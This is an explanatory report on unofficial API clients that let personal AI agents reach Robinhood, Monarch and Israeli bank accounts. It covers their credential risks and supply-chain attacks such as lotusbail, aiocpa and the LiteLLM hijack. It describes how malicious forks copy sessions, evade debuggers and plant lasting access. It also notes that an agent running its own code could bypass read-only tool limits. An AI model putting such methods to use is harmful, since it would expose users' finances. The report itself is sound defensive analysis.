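# Unofficial API clients for banks, brokerages and budgeting apps, and the risk they bring to personal AI agents

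## What is an unofficial API client, and why do AI agents use one?

An unofficial API client is a program that outsiders wrote, without a company's approval, to log in to the company's service as one of its customers. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one piece of software can send to another. Every banking, brokerage or budgeting app uses one to fetch balances and transactions from the company's servers. Some companies publish an API for other developers to use, but the one behind a company's own app is usually a private API, which the company doesn't document or offer to anyone else. Its requests still pass through the customer's phone or browser, so a patient programmer can observe them and write software that sends the same ones.

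Hobbyists have done this with financial apps since at least 2016, mostly to automate trades or fill in a household budget. The same software is now also used by personal AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for one person using that person's accounts and tools. Many of these tasks involve money, such as checking what the family spent on groceries or whether too much of a portfolio is in one stock. Agents often get the data they need through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an AI model through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. If the bank or brokerage doesn't run an MCP server, a volunteer can make one by wrapping an unofficial client.

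### Logging in as the customer

Robinhood, a US brokerage that operates mostly through a phone app, is a well-documented case. A programmer started writing down its private API in May 2016, and the resulting *Unofficial Documentation of Robinhood Trade's Private API* had 1,691 GitHub stars (roughly, bookmarks on the code-hosting site) in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Anyone can request a stock quote from Robinhood's servers, but a request that touches an account must include a session token. The server issues this secret after login, and whoever holds it can act as the user until it expires or someone revokes it. The guide covers orders, linked bank accounts and transfers over ACH, the US network for bank-to-bank payments. Its author found Robinhood's error messages so specific that they nearly documented the API.

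Multi-factor login requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from an authenticator app or a tap on a phone that the company already recognizes. An unofficial client has to get past that step too, and the usual solutions leave valuable credentials on the user's computer. The setup instructions for robinhood-mcp, on PyPI's *Read-only MCP server for Robinhood portfolio research* page, ask for the username, the password and, from people who use an authenticator app, the secret from which that app computes its codes. Anyone who copies all three has both factors. With a newer client, described on PyPI's *pyhood* page, the user approves one login in the Robinhood app, and pyhood then stores tokens with which it can renew the session "without a password, device approval prompt, or human in the loop". Its developers did this because scripts that used older clients would run for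 a few days and then stall on an approval prompt that nobody was there to tap. Without that prompt, the user also loses a chance to notice something odd.

### Four ways to reach an account

The cleanest route is an official API with OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an app limited, revocable access without sharing a password. The user logs in on the institution's own page and approves the request, and the institution gives the app a token. Robinhood (2026) opened such a route to agents in May, limited to money that the customer moves into a dedicated account. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* guide shows an outside tool connecting to it through OAuth.

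A data aggregator, such as Plaid, MX or Finicity, collects account data from many institutions for other apps. Robinhood uses Plaid, for example. According to its *Money movements* help page, customers can link a bank account through Plaid by picking the bank and logging in. When an agent uses an aggregator, it sends its request to the aggregator, which fetches the data from the bank. Depending on the bank, the aggregator may hold an OAuth token or, under the older practice of screen scraping, the customer's password.

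An unofficial client works without the institution's permission and without an aggregator. The last route, driving a browser, requires no knowledge of the private API, because a script or an agent opens the bank's website, types the customer's password and reads the pages. Some unofficial clients are packaged tools that do exactly this, so the bottom two rows of the table overlap.

| Route | Who holds the credential | What it permits | Who can revoke it | Who has vetted the software |
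|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official API with OAuth | The agent's software holds a token; the password stays with the customer | What the customer approved, within the institution's limits | Customer or institution, with no change of password | The institution, for its own side only |
| Data aggregator | The aggregator holds a token or the password; the agent holds a key to the aggregator | Mostly reading | Customer, aggregator or institution | The aggregator, for its own systems; often nobody, for the program that links it to the agent |
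| Unofficial client | The user's computer, and any code that runs in the same process | Potentially anything the customer can do in the app | Customer, by logging out everywhere or changing the password; institution, by ending the session | Nobody has to |
| Browser with the user's password | The user's computer or the agent's provider | Whatever the website allows after login | Customer, by changing the password; institution, by blocking the login | The bank, for the website; nobody has to, for the script |

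Deleting a session token from one machine does not revoke it. The developer of *Cairn*, a personal Robinhood agent on GitHub, tells users that they can disconnect at any time by deleting the token from their own machine. This stops Cairn, but a copy that somebody else took beforehand keeps working until Robinhood's server rejects it.

An agent that connects through an aggregator can still depend on volunteer code. Conare's *Bank MCP Server* page describes an open-source server that reaches more than 15,000 institutions through five established providers. The providers are companies with a business to protect, but the server that connects them to the AI model is another package the user downloads on trust. It can leak or damage less, because it offers no transfers and never needs to see a bank password where the provider handles the login.

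### What the clients can do

The best-known Robinhood client is robin_stocks, a Python library. On December 15, 2025, it had 1,976 stars, 311 open issues and 526 forks, which are copies that other people can develop separately, according to Good First Issue's *jmfernandes/robin_stocks*. Its code was last updated that May, and Socket's *robin-stocks* page lists one maintainer. According to the Robin Stocks documentation, the library can buy and sell stocks, options and cryptocurrency, cancel all open orders, transfer money to and from a linked bank, and unlink the bank. Robin Stocks' *Robinhood Functions* reference also lists functions that read the customer's home address, date of birth, Social Security or tax number, income and net worth, which is more than a portfolio tracker would need. The maintainer cautions that the app warns a customer before an order goes through but the library does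 not, so responsible use is up to the user.

The robinhood-mcp server is built on robin_stocks and gives an AI model 13 read-only tools for data such as positions, quotes, dividends and analyst ratings. Version 0.1.2 came out on March 8, 2026 (PyPI, 2026), and Socket's *robinhood-mcp* page showed only 159 weekly downloads in August. Its developer, Jack Arturo, disclaims responsibility for account restrictions, wrong data and financial losses. Another server, listed on Glama's *pyhood-mcp* page, wraps pyhood and lets the model place and cancel orders. Its disclaimer makes the user responsible for every trade and sensibly recommends checking each order before it executes, although the product is meant for "automated trading".

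For banks, the most developed family of unofficial clients comes from Israel. The library israeli-bank-scrapers and its forks mostly work by starting a copy of Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, logging in with the customer's details and returning balances and transactions. The details required vary by institution. The scraper for the card company Isracard, for example, requires a national identity number and six digits of the card as well as the password. The maintainer of one fork, described on Pkg Stats' *@hirez10/israeli-bank-scrapers* page, has changed the logging to record fewer secrets but does not claim that the code is "fully secure". Another fork, Israeli Bank Scrapers' *@sergienko4/israeli-bank-scrapers*, covers 18 banks and card companies, and its page advertises that it gets past websites' defences against bots. *Israeli Bank MCP* connects the original library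 to AI models. The security section of its page begins "Please do not attempt this at home" and says the project is cool but probably a bad idea.

Unofficial clients can supply data to budgeting apps or extract it from them. Several projects feed the Israeli scrapers' output into YNAB, Actual Budget or Firefly III, which are programs for tracking household spending. Other volunteers have written clients that log in to a budgeting app itself, such as Monarch in the United States.

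It is hard to tell how many people use these tools. Pkg Stats' *israeli-bank-scrapers* page listed 6,660 downloads for the original library in April 2026, and the hirez10 fork had 1,785 in June, but neither figure came with the period it covers. The weekly counts are too few to establish growth. Snyk's *israeli-bank-scrapers* page showed 270 in November 2024 and Socket's *israeli-bank-scrapers* page showed 947 in December 2025, but the later figure was itself down 37%. Download counts also don't measure the number of users. As PyPI Stats explains for Python packages, services that mirror the whole registry add to the totals, and one person's automated job can download the same package every night. The 159 weekly downloads of robinhood-mcp could easily come from a few dozen people. By comparison, Robinhood says more than 150,000 customers had opened its official agent accounts by late September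 2026.

### Reading data and moving money

A client that can only read an account can still do lasting harm. Transactions, an address and a tax number are enough for identity theft or a very convincing phone call from "the bank", and leaked information can't be taken back. But a thief would need to commit a further fraud to turn that information into money. A client that can trade or transfer can lose money directly, either through a thief or through a model that misreads an instruction and, for example, sells a portfolio at a bad moment. The risk is most direct when the client has a function that moves cash. Both robin_stocks and pyhood have one, as does a client for the statistics language R, whose manual has an entry titled *Place an ACH transfer to and from your RobinHood account*, with "deposit" and "withdraw" as the two options.

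Whether a setup is truly read-only depends on where the limit is enforced. If the institution issues a read-only token, its server will refuse any order sent with that token. The robinhood-mcp server instead limits the model to 13 tools that only read data, which protects against a confused model that has no other tools. But the user's credentials are for an ordinary Robinhood login, which is not read-only, and robin_stocks is installed alongside with all its order and withdrawal functions. Malicious code anywhere in that process could bypass the tool limit, and so could an agent that can run its own programs on the same computer, as coding agents can.

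The Israeli scrapers have the same gap. Their code only fetches transactions, but the password gives access to the bank's whole website, and what a thief could do there depends on what else the bank checks before a transfer. Official connections can also allow harmful actions. Open Banking Tracker's *Banks with MCP Servers* directory lists Griffin, a UK bank whose own server lets agents open accounts and make payments, although in that case the bank chose what agents can do.

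### Why people use them anyway

AI agents often use an unofficial client because they have no alternative. *Banks With MCP Servers (7 live and beta)*, a directory, listed seven banks with official servers by May 2026, while Open Banking Tracker covers more than 50,000 banks and other institutions. Aggregators reach many of the rest, but not all. The 15,000 institutions available through Bank MCP Server are in the US and Europe, so a customer of Bank Leumi in Tel Aviv can't use it to connect their account. Where an official API exists, it may cover only part of an account. Pyhood uses Robinhood's official API for cryptocurrency, but relies on the private API for stocks, options, retirement accounts and statements. Its developers were still releasing new versions in November 2026, half a year after Robinhood gave agents official access through a separate account that starts empty. That account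 may be of little use to someone who wants an agent to manage an existing retirement account.

Unofficial clients are also free and need no contract, whereas aggregators sell mainly to businesses. And they save a careful budgeter from visiting each bank's website and copying the transactions by hand, which one Israeli importer's GitHub page describes as the most annoying part of keeping a budget.

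Some people also use unofficial clients to keep control of their data. The Israeli library's slogan is "Get closer to your own data!", and Cairn's developer stresses that there is no Cairn server and that the login stays on the user's machine. This preference is reasonable, because each additional company that stores a bank login could lose it. But keeping data on the user's machine only helps if the software there is trustworthy, and some setups send it elsewhere. Moneyman, a project that uses the Israeli scrapers, can run on GitHub's computers, which then need the bank credentials too.

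### The part the user does not see

Almost everyone who writes such a program reuses code that other developers have published as packages. Anyone can download these from a public package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency, and the installer automatically downloads a program's dependencies, along with their own dependencies. The robinhood-mcp instructions for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, have the user put a few lines in a settings file: the Robinhood username, the password, and a command that downloads the package from PyPI and runs it, without specifying a version. The command also brings in robin_stocks, FastMCP (a toolkit for building MCP servers), and their dependencies. The user doesn't see these packages in the chat window, only the answer to a question about dividends, for example.

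DepScope's page for *bank-scrapers*, another bank client, listed 11 direct dependencies in May 2026, including tools for spreadsheets, cryptocurrency and disguised browsing. The package had one maintainer and 530 weekly downloads. DepScope rated it "safe to use", with 70 points out of 100, based on factors such as recent maintenance, maturity and the absence of known vulnerabilities. Those are useful signs, but a package can have all of them even if no outsider has read its code.

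The registries do not fill that gap. PyPI's operators describe it as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". Staff and outside researchers remove malicious packages when they find them, but they make no promises about any particular package. PyPI does verify that the pyhood files came from the publisher it names, which rules out some kinds of tampering in transit but doesn't show whether the publisher is trustworthy or has lost control of the account.

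Picking the right package takes care. Besides the original israeli-bank-scrapers, npm has a "core" edition, the two maintained forks, and an old copy named israeli-bank-scrapers-fork, which had 10 downloads on Pkg Stats' *israeli-bank-scrapers-fork* page in May 2026. The names differ by a prefix or a suffix, and each package asks for a bank password. The instructions for pyhood-mcp, which can place real orders, give a download address with "YOUR_USERNAME" where the code owner's name should be, so the user, or the agent installing it, has to work out whose copy to trust.

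## What does an agent have to trust to read one budgeting account?

Monarch is a US budgeting app that combines a household's bank accounts, cards, loans and investments. Volunteers have long written unofficial clients for it, and the first is no longer maintained. Monarch also runs an official connector for AI agents, so the two routes can be compared on the same account. Someone who asks an agent "What did we spend on groceries last month?" through an unofficial client relies on at least seven parties. Most people could probably name three of them: the AI company, Monarch and the bank.

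### One library and its descendants

Many of the unofficial Monarch clients descend from monarchmoney, a Python library by the GitHub user hammem. According to hammem's *Monarch Money* page on PyPI, the library logs in with the customer's email, password and, if needed, a second factor. It saves the session and can read accounts, holdings, budgets and transactions, and edit or delete many of them. The last version is 0.1.15.

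In *Monarch Money Community*, another developer, bradleyseanf, describes the original as no longer maintained and offers a fork, monarchmoneycommunity, which fixes faults that had stopped the original from working. But hammem's PyPI page has no such warning, and anyone who installs "monarchmoney" still gets the old code. DepScope's *monarchmoney* page showed 22,798 weekly downloads. Automated jobs may account for many of those, but the number is high for a library that reportedly doesn't work. DepScope gave the library full marks for security, with no known vulnerabilities, and 64 out of 100 overall.

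The fork has a new name in the registry, but programs still import it as "monarchmoney". Other developers therefore didn't have to rewrite their code, but nobody can tell from the import line whose code will run. If both packages are installed in the same Python installation, one overwrites the other's files. A user or coding agent who sees an error about a missing module named monarchmoney will quite likely install the package with that name, which is the unmaintained one.

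A developer called keithah made a rival fork, monarchmoney-enhanced, to fix login errors and support the codes that Monarch sends by email, according to keithah's *Monarch Money* page on PyPI. Like the original, that fork has since been abandoned, and keithah's notice on GitHub sends users to a new library written in TypeScript. This is awkward for anyone using *Monarch Money MCP Server Enhanced*, which automatically turns every method of monarchmoney-enhanced into a tool for an AI model. 312-dev offers another fork with the same import name, which users install straight from GitHub, and hakimelek's *Monarch Money (Node.js)* is a separate client for JavaScript programs.

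The MCP servers are built on these libraries. One of the most thoroughly documented is robcerda's *Monarch Money MCP Server*, which uses bradleyseanf's fork and gives the model 67 tools. vargahis's fork of that server, also called *Monarch Money MCP Server*, has 37 tools and is on PyPI as "monarch-mcp". mikelane's *monarch-mcp*, in the registry for the Rust language, and "monarch-mcp-jamiew", on PyPI, are two other programs.

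Users can't always verify where a copy of a server came from. PyPI has a repackaged *Monarch Money MCP Server* with robcerda's name in the package name, but it is an old version that still uses hammem's library. Its page repeats robcerda's instructions, including the address of the original code. However, whoever uploaded the package did not use PyPI's Trusted Publishing feature, which ties an upload to its source repository, so users have no verified link between the package and that code. Robcerda tells users to copy the code from GitHub, but the install command on Claude Code Marketplaces' *Monarch Mcp Server* page requests whatever package is published as "monarch-mcp-server".

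### Following one question to the bank

Suppose the user has installed robcerda's server on a laptop and connected it to Claude Desktop. The app sends the question about groceries to Anthropic's servers, along with a description of the available tools. The model picks a tool, probably get_transactions, and fills in last month's dates. Claude Desktop then passes this call to the MCP server, an ordinary Python program running on the laptop.

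The server takes the saved session from the system keyring, where the operating system keeps passwords, and calls a function in monarchmoneycommunity. The library writes the request in GraphQL, a query language in which a client lists the fields it needs, and its dependencies send it. Hammem's original has three direct dependencies: gql, which handles GraphQL; aiohttp, which sends requests over the web; and oathtool, which computes login codes from the secret behind an authenticator app. The community fork accepts only version 4.0 of gql. These packages have dependencies of their own.

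Monarch's private API checks the session and replies, usually with transactions that Monarch already has. A separate tool on the server, refresh_accounts, requests newer data. Whether old or new, the data reaches Monarch through Plaid, Finicity or MX rather than directly from the bank, as Monarch's *Understanding Data Providers and Connections* explains. The transactions then go back through the library and the server to the model, which adds up the grocery spending.

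| Link | Who controls it | What they could see | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The AI company | The question and all data that the tools return | Which tools run, and with what values |
| MCP server | robcerda | The session, and everything in the Monarch account | Monarch's records, and the data that the model receives |
| Library | bradleyseanf | The same as the MCP server | The same as the MCP server |
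| Dependencies | Several other maintainers | The same as the MCP server | The same as the MCP server |
| Private API | Monarch | Everything in the Monarch account | The records, and whether the client works at all |
| Data aggregator | Plaid, Finicity or MX | Data from the linked accounts, and in some cases the bank login | What reaches Monarch |
| Bank | The bank | The customer's accounts there | The original records, and the aggregator's access |

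The entries for the server, the library and the dependencies are the same because all of this code runs in one process. A package that only formats queries doesn't need to read the session, but Python doesn't stop it from reading it. On an ordinary installation, the code could also read the user's other files.

The word "could" matters in this table because Robcerda and bradleyseanf don't receive anybody's transactions. The data goes from Monarch to the user's laptop and on to the AI company. They could gain access only by publishing a version that sends data elsewhere, and so could a thief who took over one of their accounts. The user relies on them not doing this, on nobody else doing it in their name, and on somebody noticing quickly if it happens. The AI company receives the transactions every time, even when none of the software is malicious.

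The possible damage is also limited. None of the 67 tools moves money, editing a transaction in Monarch doesn't change the bank's record of it, and Monarch stores only the last four digits of account numbers. A Monarch client is therefore considerably safer than one that can withdraw from a brokerage. But a thief could read the household's balances, debts, investments, spending history and members' names, often across every institution the family uses. The community library also has functions for deleting transactions and whole accounts from Monarch, so an attacker, or an agent acting by mistake, could erase years of records.

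### How the session is stored

According to robcerda, a Monarch session gives full read and write access and "does not expire on its own". The community library's documentation says only that sessions can last several months. Either way, a thief who copies a session has plenty of time to use it.

On a Mac or a Windows PC, robcerda's server keeps the session in the system keyring. Some users run the server in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and no keyring, so it saves the session to a file instead. In a Linux container, that file is plain text, and it can be read by the machine's administrator, any other container that shares the same storage, and anyone who obtains a backup. People often choose containers out of caution, and this one does keep the server's code away from the user's other files, but it also makes the session, the most valuable secret, easier to copy.

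Robcerda discloses this and advises users to treat the storage like a password. The container also starts in a read-only mode with only 35 of the 67 tools available, because the server doesn't check who is calling it over the network. Outside a container, all 67 tools are on by default. As with the Robinhood server described earlier, read-only mode limits the tools but not the session, so it wouldn't hinder a thief who had the file.

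Other servers require more. Like robinhood-mcp, jamiew's *monarch mcp* requires the user to put the email, password and authenticator secret in the settings of the program that runs the agent. A thief with all three could keep creating new sessions, whereas a stolen session works only until someone ends it. An agent skill (an add-on with instructions and code) listed on ClawKit's *Monarch Money* page requires the same three credentials. The documentation for an older server, on the directory page *Monarch Money*, warns that the authenticator secret gives full access to the account.

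### What broke, and where users went next

Monarch doesn't promise to keep its private API stable for outsiders, and its engineers change it when the company's own apps need something different. Any such change can break the unofficial clients without warning. At first the original maintainer, hammem, kept up. When Monarch changed how logins are authorized, he released a fix, recorded in NewReleases' *hammem/monarchmoney v.0.1.14*. Users who updated could keep using the client without having to trust a new developer.

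Later changes to the login process caused users more trouble. Monarch may now email a one-time code when a customer logs in from a new device, even if the customer has never turned on multi-factor login. A program that isn't written to handle this step fails in a confusing way. In *Issue with Monarch Money*, a thread on the forum for the home-automation project Home Assistant, one user reported that the Monarch integration had started to require a multi-factor code although the feature was off. The user couldn't find anywhere to ask about it. Email codes may well have been the cause, and keithah's fork was made partly to handle them.

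Monarch's *What's New* announced on October 16, 2025, that the company was migrating from monarchmoney.com to monarch.com. The change was minor for customers. Monarch said that old links would redirect and that they might have to log in again. But the libraries contain the API's address in their code, and bradleyseanf lists the change among the problems that kept hammem's original library from working. Hammem's users now had to choose another maintainer or give up their automation.

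Monarch changed its API again in May 2026. According to Robcerda's documentation, a session token copied before then may no longer work alone, and affected users should supply the cookies from a browser that is already logged in. Cookies are small pieces of data that a website uses to recognize a returning visitor, and these contain a live session. The user saves them in a text file for the setup program to read. This does little harm if the program is trustworthy and the user deletes the file, but it is a bad habit to learn, because anyone who can persuade a user to hand over such cookies gets past both the password and the second factor.

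Monarch also sometimes blocks logins that appear to come from a program. It has good reason to, since criminals use programs to test stolen passwords. But Monarch can't easily distinguish a criminal's script from a customer's budgeting tool, and a customer whose tool stops working has one more reason to look for a different client.

One break came from the MCP toolkit rather than from Monarch. An earlier version of robcerda's instructions had Claude Desktop start the server with a command that fetched the newest release of the toolkit at each launch. When the toolkit's developers published version 2.0, every installation broke, and users saw only a message that the server had disconnected. That release was legitimate, but a malicious one would have reached the same computers the same way, presumably without breaking anything. Robcerda has since switched to a lockfile, but the sample settings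 for read-only mode leave out the option that enforces the lockfile, and the repackaged copy on PyPI still has the old command.

These breaks matter for security because they push users to switch to another developer's code. The budget has stopped updating, the error message is unhelpful, and a search turns up a dozen projects with nearly the same name. It looks sensible to pick one whose developer says it fixes the login. Honest forks such as bradleyseanf's make that claim, and a malicious one would too. None of the forks named here is known to be malicious, but a user who has changed maintainers twice has twice decided whom to trust with a full financial history, probably in a hurry and without reading the code. Some users don't make the decision themselves, since robcerda suggests asking Meta's agent Muse to install the server.

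### Monarch's own connector

Monarch first let customers try an official MCP server earlier in 2026, then paused it. Monarch's *What's New* page dates the announcement of its return to October 21. Releasebot's *Monarch Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which gives no reason for the pause. Customers who had switched to the official server lost access during the pause, and the volunteers' clients were an obvious substitute.

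With Monarch's connector, no volunteer's server or library runs on the customer's computer. According to Monarch's *Connect Your AI Tools to Your Finances*, the customer gives the agent the address of Monarch's server and approves the connection through OAuth, without sharing the password. Monarch's server surely uses open-source packages too, but Monarch's engineers choose and monitor them, which most customers could not do for themselves.

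Customers can grant read-only access, which is the default, or permission to read and write. Monarch's server refuses a change if the customer hasn't approved writing, so the permission limits what the token can do, which a shortened list of tools doesn't. Customers can also see each connected tool in their settings, with its permissions and the time it was last active, and disconnect it immediately.

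Before choosing permissions, the customer has to accept that Monarch will report some information to the companies that supply its data. When an agent reads data that Monarch got from Plaid, Monarch tells Plaid the name of the app, the time of access and a user ID, but doesn't send the transactions or balances again. The loss of privacy is modest because Plaid already has the financial data, though it does learn which AI product the customer uses with it.

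The official route still requires a good deal of trust. A customer can't limit an agent to certain accounts or dates, so an agent allowed to look up grocery spending can also read investment accounts. Monarch can't undo an agent's changes, and it doesn't give customers an audit log of what an agent requested and received. Its apps show the edit history of each transaction, which would help someone trace a wrong category, but not what an agent has read. If an agent downloaded five years of transactions to answer a question about last month, the customer would have no record of it from Monarch. Once the data reaches the AI company, that company's policies and the customer's settings there govern its use.

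For most people who only want to ask questions about their spending, the connector is the better choice. The main exception is accounts that reach Monarch through Finicity, which the connector leaves out while the two companies work out terms for access by AI tools. Monarch says brokerage accounts at Fidelity, a large US investment company, are particularly affected. If a household keeps most of its savings there, an agent could answer questions about groceries correctly and still get the family's net worth badly wrong. Monarch publishes a list of the affected institutions, but customers have to know to look for it.

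An unofficial client shouldn't have this gap, because it logs in as the customer and uses the API behind Monarch's own app, where the Fidelity account appears with all the others. Robcerda's server has tools for reading investment holdings and balance history, which a Fidelity customer would miss in the official connector.

Some customers can solve the problem by switching the account to Plaid or MX. Since September 2026 this takes only a few steps and keeps the account's history. But Monarch warns that switching can change which data is available and that Finicity may remain the best option for some institutions. Monarch hopes to add the missing accounts soon. Until then, a Fidelity customer who can't switch has to accept incomplete answers or trust the volunteers' code. Using the official connector for everything else doesn't reduce that risk much, because the unofficial client's session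 still covers the whole Monarch account.

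## How have client packages been turned against their users?

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious version of an established unofficial client for a bank, brokerage or budgeting app. The most similar incidents involve packages that connect to a messaging service, a payment service or a cryptocurrency exchange, plus a few general programming tools. Several of these packages worked as expected while also sending users' passwords, tokens or messages to a thief.

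The incidents fall into four kinds, depending on how the malicious code reached its users.

| Kind | What the attacker does | Main cases | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile fork | Copies somebody else's working client, adds malicious code and publishes it under a new name | lotusbail | About six months, and still available when researchers reported it | More than 56,000 |
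| Hostile maintainer | Publishes an ordinary package, then adds malicious code to a later version | aiocpa | About 24 hours | Unclear |
| Hijacked release | Steals a publisher's credentials and releases a malicious version under the genuine name | dYdX clients, LiteLLM, telnyx | LiteLLM: 2 hours 32 minutes; telnyx: 3 hours 42 minutes; dYdX: unclear | LiteLLM: more than 119,000; others: unclear |
| Lookalike name | Publishes a new package whose name suggests a link to a well-known one | ccxt-mexc-futures | Unclear | At least 1,065 |

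### A fork that copied every message

The case most like a Monarch or Robinhood client is lotusbail, an npm package for connecting programs to WhatsApp. Volunteers had written an unofficial client called Baileys, which logs in to WhatsApp's web service as the user. Someone copied Baileys, added malicious code and published the result as lotusbail. When the security company Koi exposed lotusbail in December 2025, it had been on npm for six months and was still available to download.

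Lotusbail did send and receive WhatsApp messages, but the attacker had wrapped an extra layer around Baileys' connection code that copied everything passing through it, including login tokens, messages, contacts and media files. The layer encrypted the copies before sending them to the attacker, so someone monitoring the network couldn't see what was leaving.

The package also gave the attacker lasting access. WhatsApp lets people link extra devices to an account with a pairing code. When a user logged in through lotusbail, the package also linked the attacker's device, and removing the package did not unlink it. Victims had to unlink it themselves in WhatsApp's settings, as Arghire points out in *NPM Package With 56,000 Downloads Steals WhatsApp Credentials, Data*. A stolen Monarch session or a renewable Robinhood token would likewise keep working after the malicious package was removed.

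Koi says the way to catch such malware is to watch what a package does while it runs, a service Koi sells. The attacker had prepared for that kind of scrutiny by including 27 traps in the code that froze the program if they detected a debugging tool.

### A maintainer who added the theft later

The malware in aiocpa came in an update to the original package, not in a stranger's fork. A developer created the package on PyPI on September 1, 2024, as a client for Crypto Pay, a cryptocurrency payment service, and published a dozen releases without malware. The next release, on November 20, sent the credentials that users supplied when they started the client to a Telegram bot. PyPI's *Malware Package Analysis* (2024) attributes the attack to the maintainer rather than to someone who had taken over the account, but it doesn't explain how PyPI ruled out a takeover.

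An outside researcher reported the package the next day, and PyPI blocked downloads a little over two hours later. The malicious code never appeared in the project's public source code on GitHub. PyPI doesn't require the files it distributes to match a project's public code, so a user who read everything on GitHub would have found an ordinary payment client.

The maintainer had also asked PyPI for the name of an existing project. Staff had not started reviewing the request when the malware was discovered, and they refused it. Such requests are fairly common and usually harmless, but a thief would gain a lot by acquiring the name of an abandoned financial client such as hammem's monarchmoney, which people still download thousands of times a week.

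### Official packages and stolen credentials

Clients that a company publishes itself can also be compromised. In early 2026, attackers released malicious versions of two packages that the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX publishes for people who write trading programs, one on npm and one on PyPI. The attackers used genuine publishing credentials, according to The Hacker News (2026), so users had no reason to treat the files differently from any other update. The npm version stole seed phrases, the lists of words from which anyone can recreate a cryptocurrency wallet. The PyPI version also contained a wallet stealer, and it let the attackers run commands on the victim's computer.

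Researchers told dYdX about the compromise on January 28. The company publicly warned users to isolate affected computers, move their funds to a new wallet from a clean machine and replace their credentials. On February 6, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, traced the Python release to a compromised PyPI account. Attackers had already hijacked a dYdX employee's npm account in 2022, so the company's approval of a package had failed to protect users at least twice. But because the packages were official, dYdX could tell users authoritatively which copies were clean. If a volunteer's client for Monarch or Robinhood were hijacked, those companies might not know.

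In March 2026 attackers hijacked LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use AI models from many companies, and telnyx, the client for a communications company of the same name. Neither package has a particular connection to finance. The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a tool developers use to look for security problems, and this exposed a token for publishing packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* from April 2026, the malicious versions collected credentials and files from the computers that installed them. If these included another developer's publishing tokens, the attackers could hijack that developer's packages too.

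Thirteen users reported LiteLLM to PyPI, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI blocked the package 72 minutes later. PyPI compared the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions with LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installs a week, and estimated that 40 to 50% of installs were set to take the newest version automatically. The others had specified an older version, so they did not get the malicious code. The telnyx attack followed on March 27. GitLab's *Telnyx has malicious code in PyPI versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2* notes that the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process on GitHub. This time PyPI's system blocked the package automatically after trusted reporters flagged it, but the malicious versions were still available for over an hour longer than LiteLLM's had been.

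Hijackings continued through the autumn, and some hit tools for building AI agents. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) described one involving MemOS, which gives agents a long-term memory. On November 17, attackers released two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, 33 minutes apart. The Hacker News reported that the versions contained a credential stealer that ran every time Python started. It was unclear how the attackers had obtained publishing access.

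These attacks matter even to someone whose financial client contains no malicious code. Users who follow the robinhood-mcp instructions store their brokerage password in a settings file, where malware from an unrelated package on the same computer could find it.

### Names that look right

The library ccxt lets programs trade on many cryptocurrency exchanges, including MEXC. In 2025 someone published ccxt-mexc-futures on PyPI, supposedly an extension for trading futures there. JFrog's *Malicious PyPI Package Hijacks MEXC Orders, Steals Crypto Tokens* confirms that it sent futures orders, along with the user's access token, to a website posing as MEXC. Other requests still went to the real exchange. The attacker had also changed how the client reported one kind of error, so that a rejected order looked filled to the trader.

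JFrog's researchers noticed the package because it hid part of its code. SC Media reported at least 1,065 downloads before PyPI removed it, and OSV lists five malicious versions.

Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet with cryptocurrency, has been a repeated target of attacks of this kind. In January 2026, *Malicious NPM package targets Polymarket crypto ecosystem* (McCarty, 2026) reported ten malicious packages aimed at cryptocurrency traders, including a fake Polymarket client. Nine more appeared within minutes of each other on May 20. SafeDep's *Polymarket npm Packages Steal Crypto Wallet Keys* explains that these had real trading functions, but asked users to paste in their wallet's private key, promised that it would stay encrypted, and sent it to the attacker. Two of them, polymarket-claude-code and polymarket-ai-agent, had names evidently meant for people who trade with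 AI tools. In July, OSV listed a malicious package called polymarket-mcp-v2, a name that resembles those of servers people install for personal agents.

In June, victims installed a malicious package without choosing it, because it came with a Polymarket trading bot they copied from GitHub. The bot's list of dependencies included clob-client-math next to the official Polymarket client. The bot never used clob-client-math, but installing the bot also ran the package, which searched the computer for wallets, saved passwords and other secrets. Somebody noticed the unused dependency and posted a public warning on June 30, about ten days after the bot appeared. Starting from that warning, SafeDep's *The Polymarket Trap* traced 30 packages published by ten accounts.

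SafeDep observes that decentralized finance software has no authoritative publisher, so the attackers could use plausible names without impersonating a famous company. The same is true of unofficial financial clients. For example, the name of the Monarch client monarch-api sounds like Monarch's own product, although its PyPI page calls it unofficial. The package may be legitimate, but users have no official Monarch library for Python to compare it with.

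### Downloads and victims

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, and automated jobs probably made up much of LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads. Attackers also inflate download counts to make their packages look established, according to ThaiCERT's *Developer Alert* (2025), a Thai government notice about lotusbail and several other malicious packages. It is unclear whether anyone did this for lotusbail. SafeDep suspects that the fake Polymarket project's 69 GitHub stars were bought or generated by bots.

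A package can also have more victims than downloads. If a business had built a customer-service bot with lotusbail, a single download would have exposed everyone who wrote to the bot.

Losses are harder still to estimate. PyPI doesn't know whether the aiocpa maintainer ever used the stolen credentials. On GitHub, 53 people copied the June trading bot, but copying a project there doesn't run it, so some may never have installed the malware.

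### Why working code passes inspection

Most people test a new client by running it, and stop looking once it shows the right balance. In Koi's words, "developers don't look for malware in code that works". A malicious package that works gets good reviews instead of the complaints that would lead someone to open its files.

Malicious code is particularly hard to spot in financial clients because their normal behavior resembles theft. They ask for a password, keep a session and send data over the internet. A programmer would immediately suspect a date-formatting package that did any of this. In a bank client, the malicious part might be one extra destination for data that the program legitimately handles.

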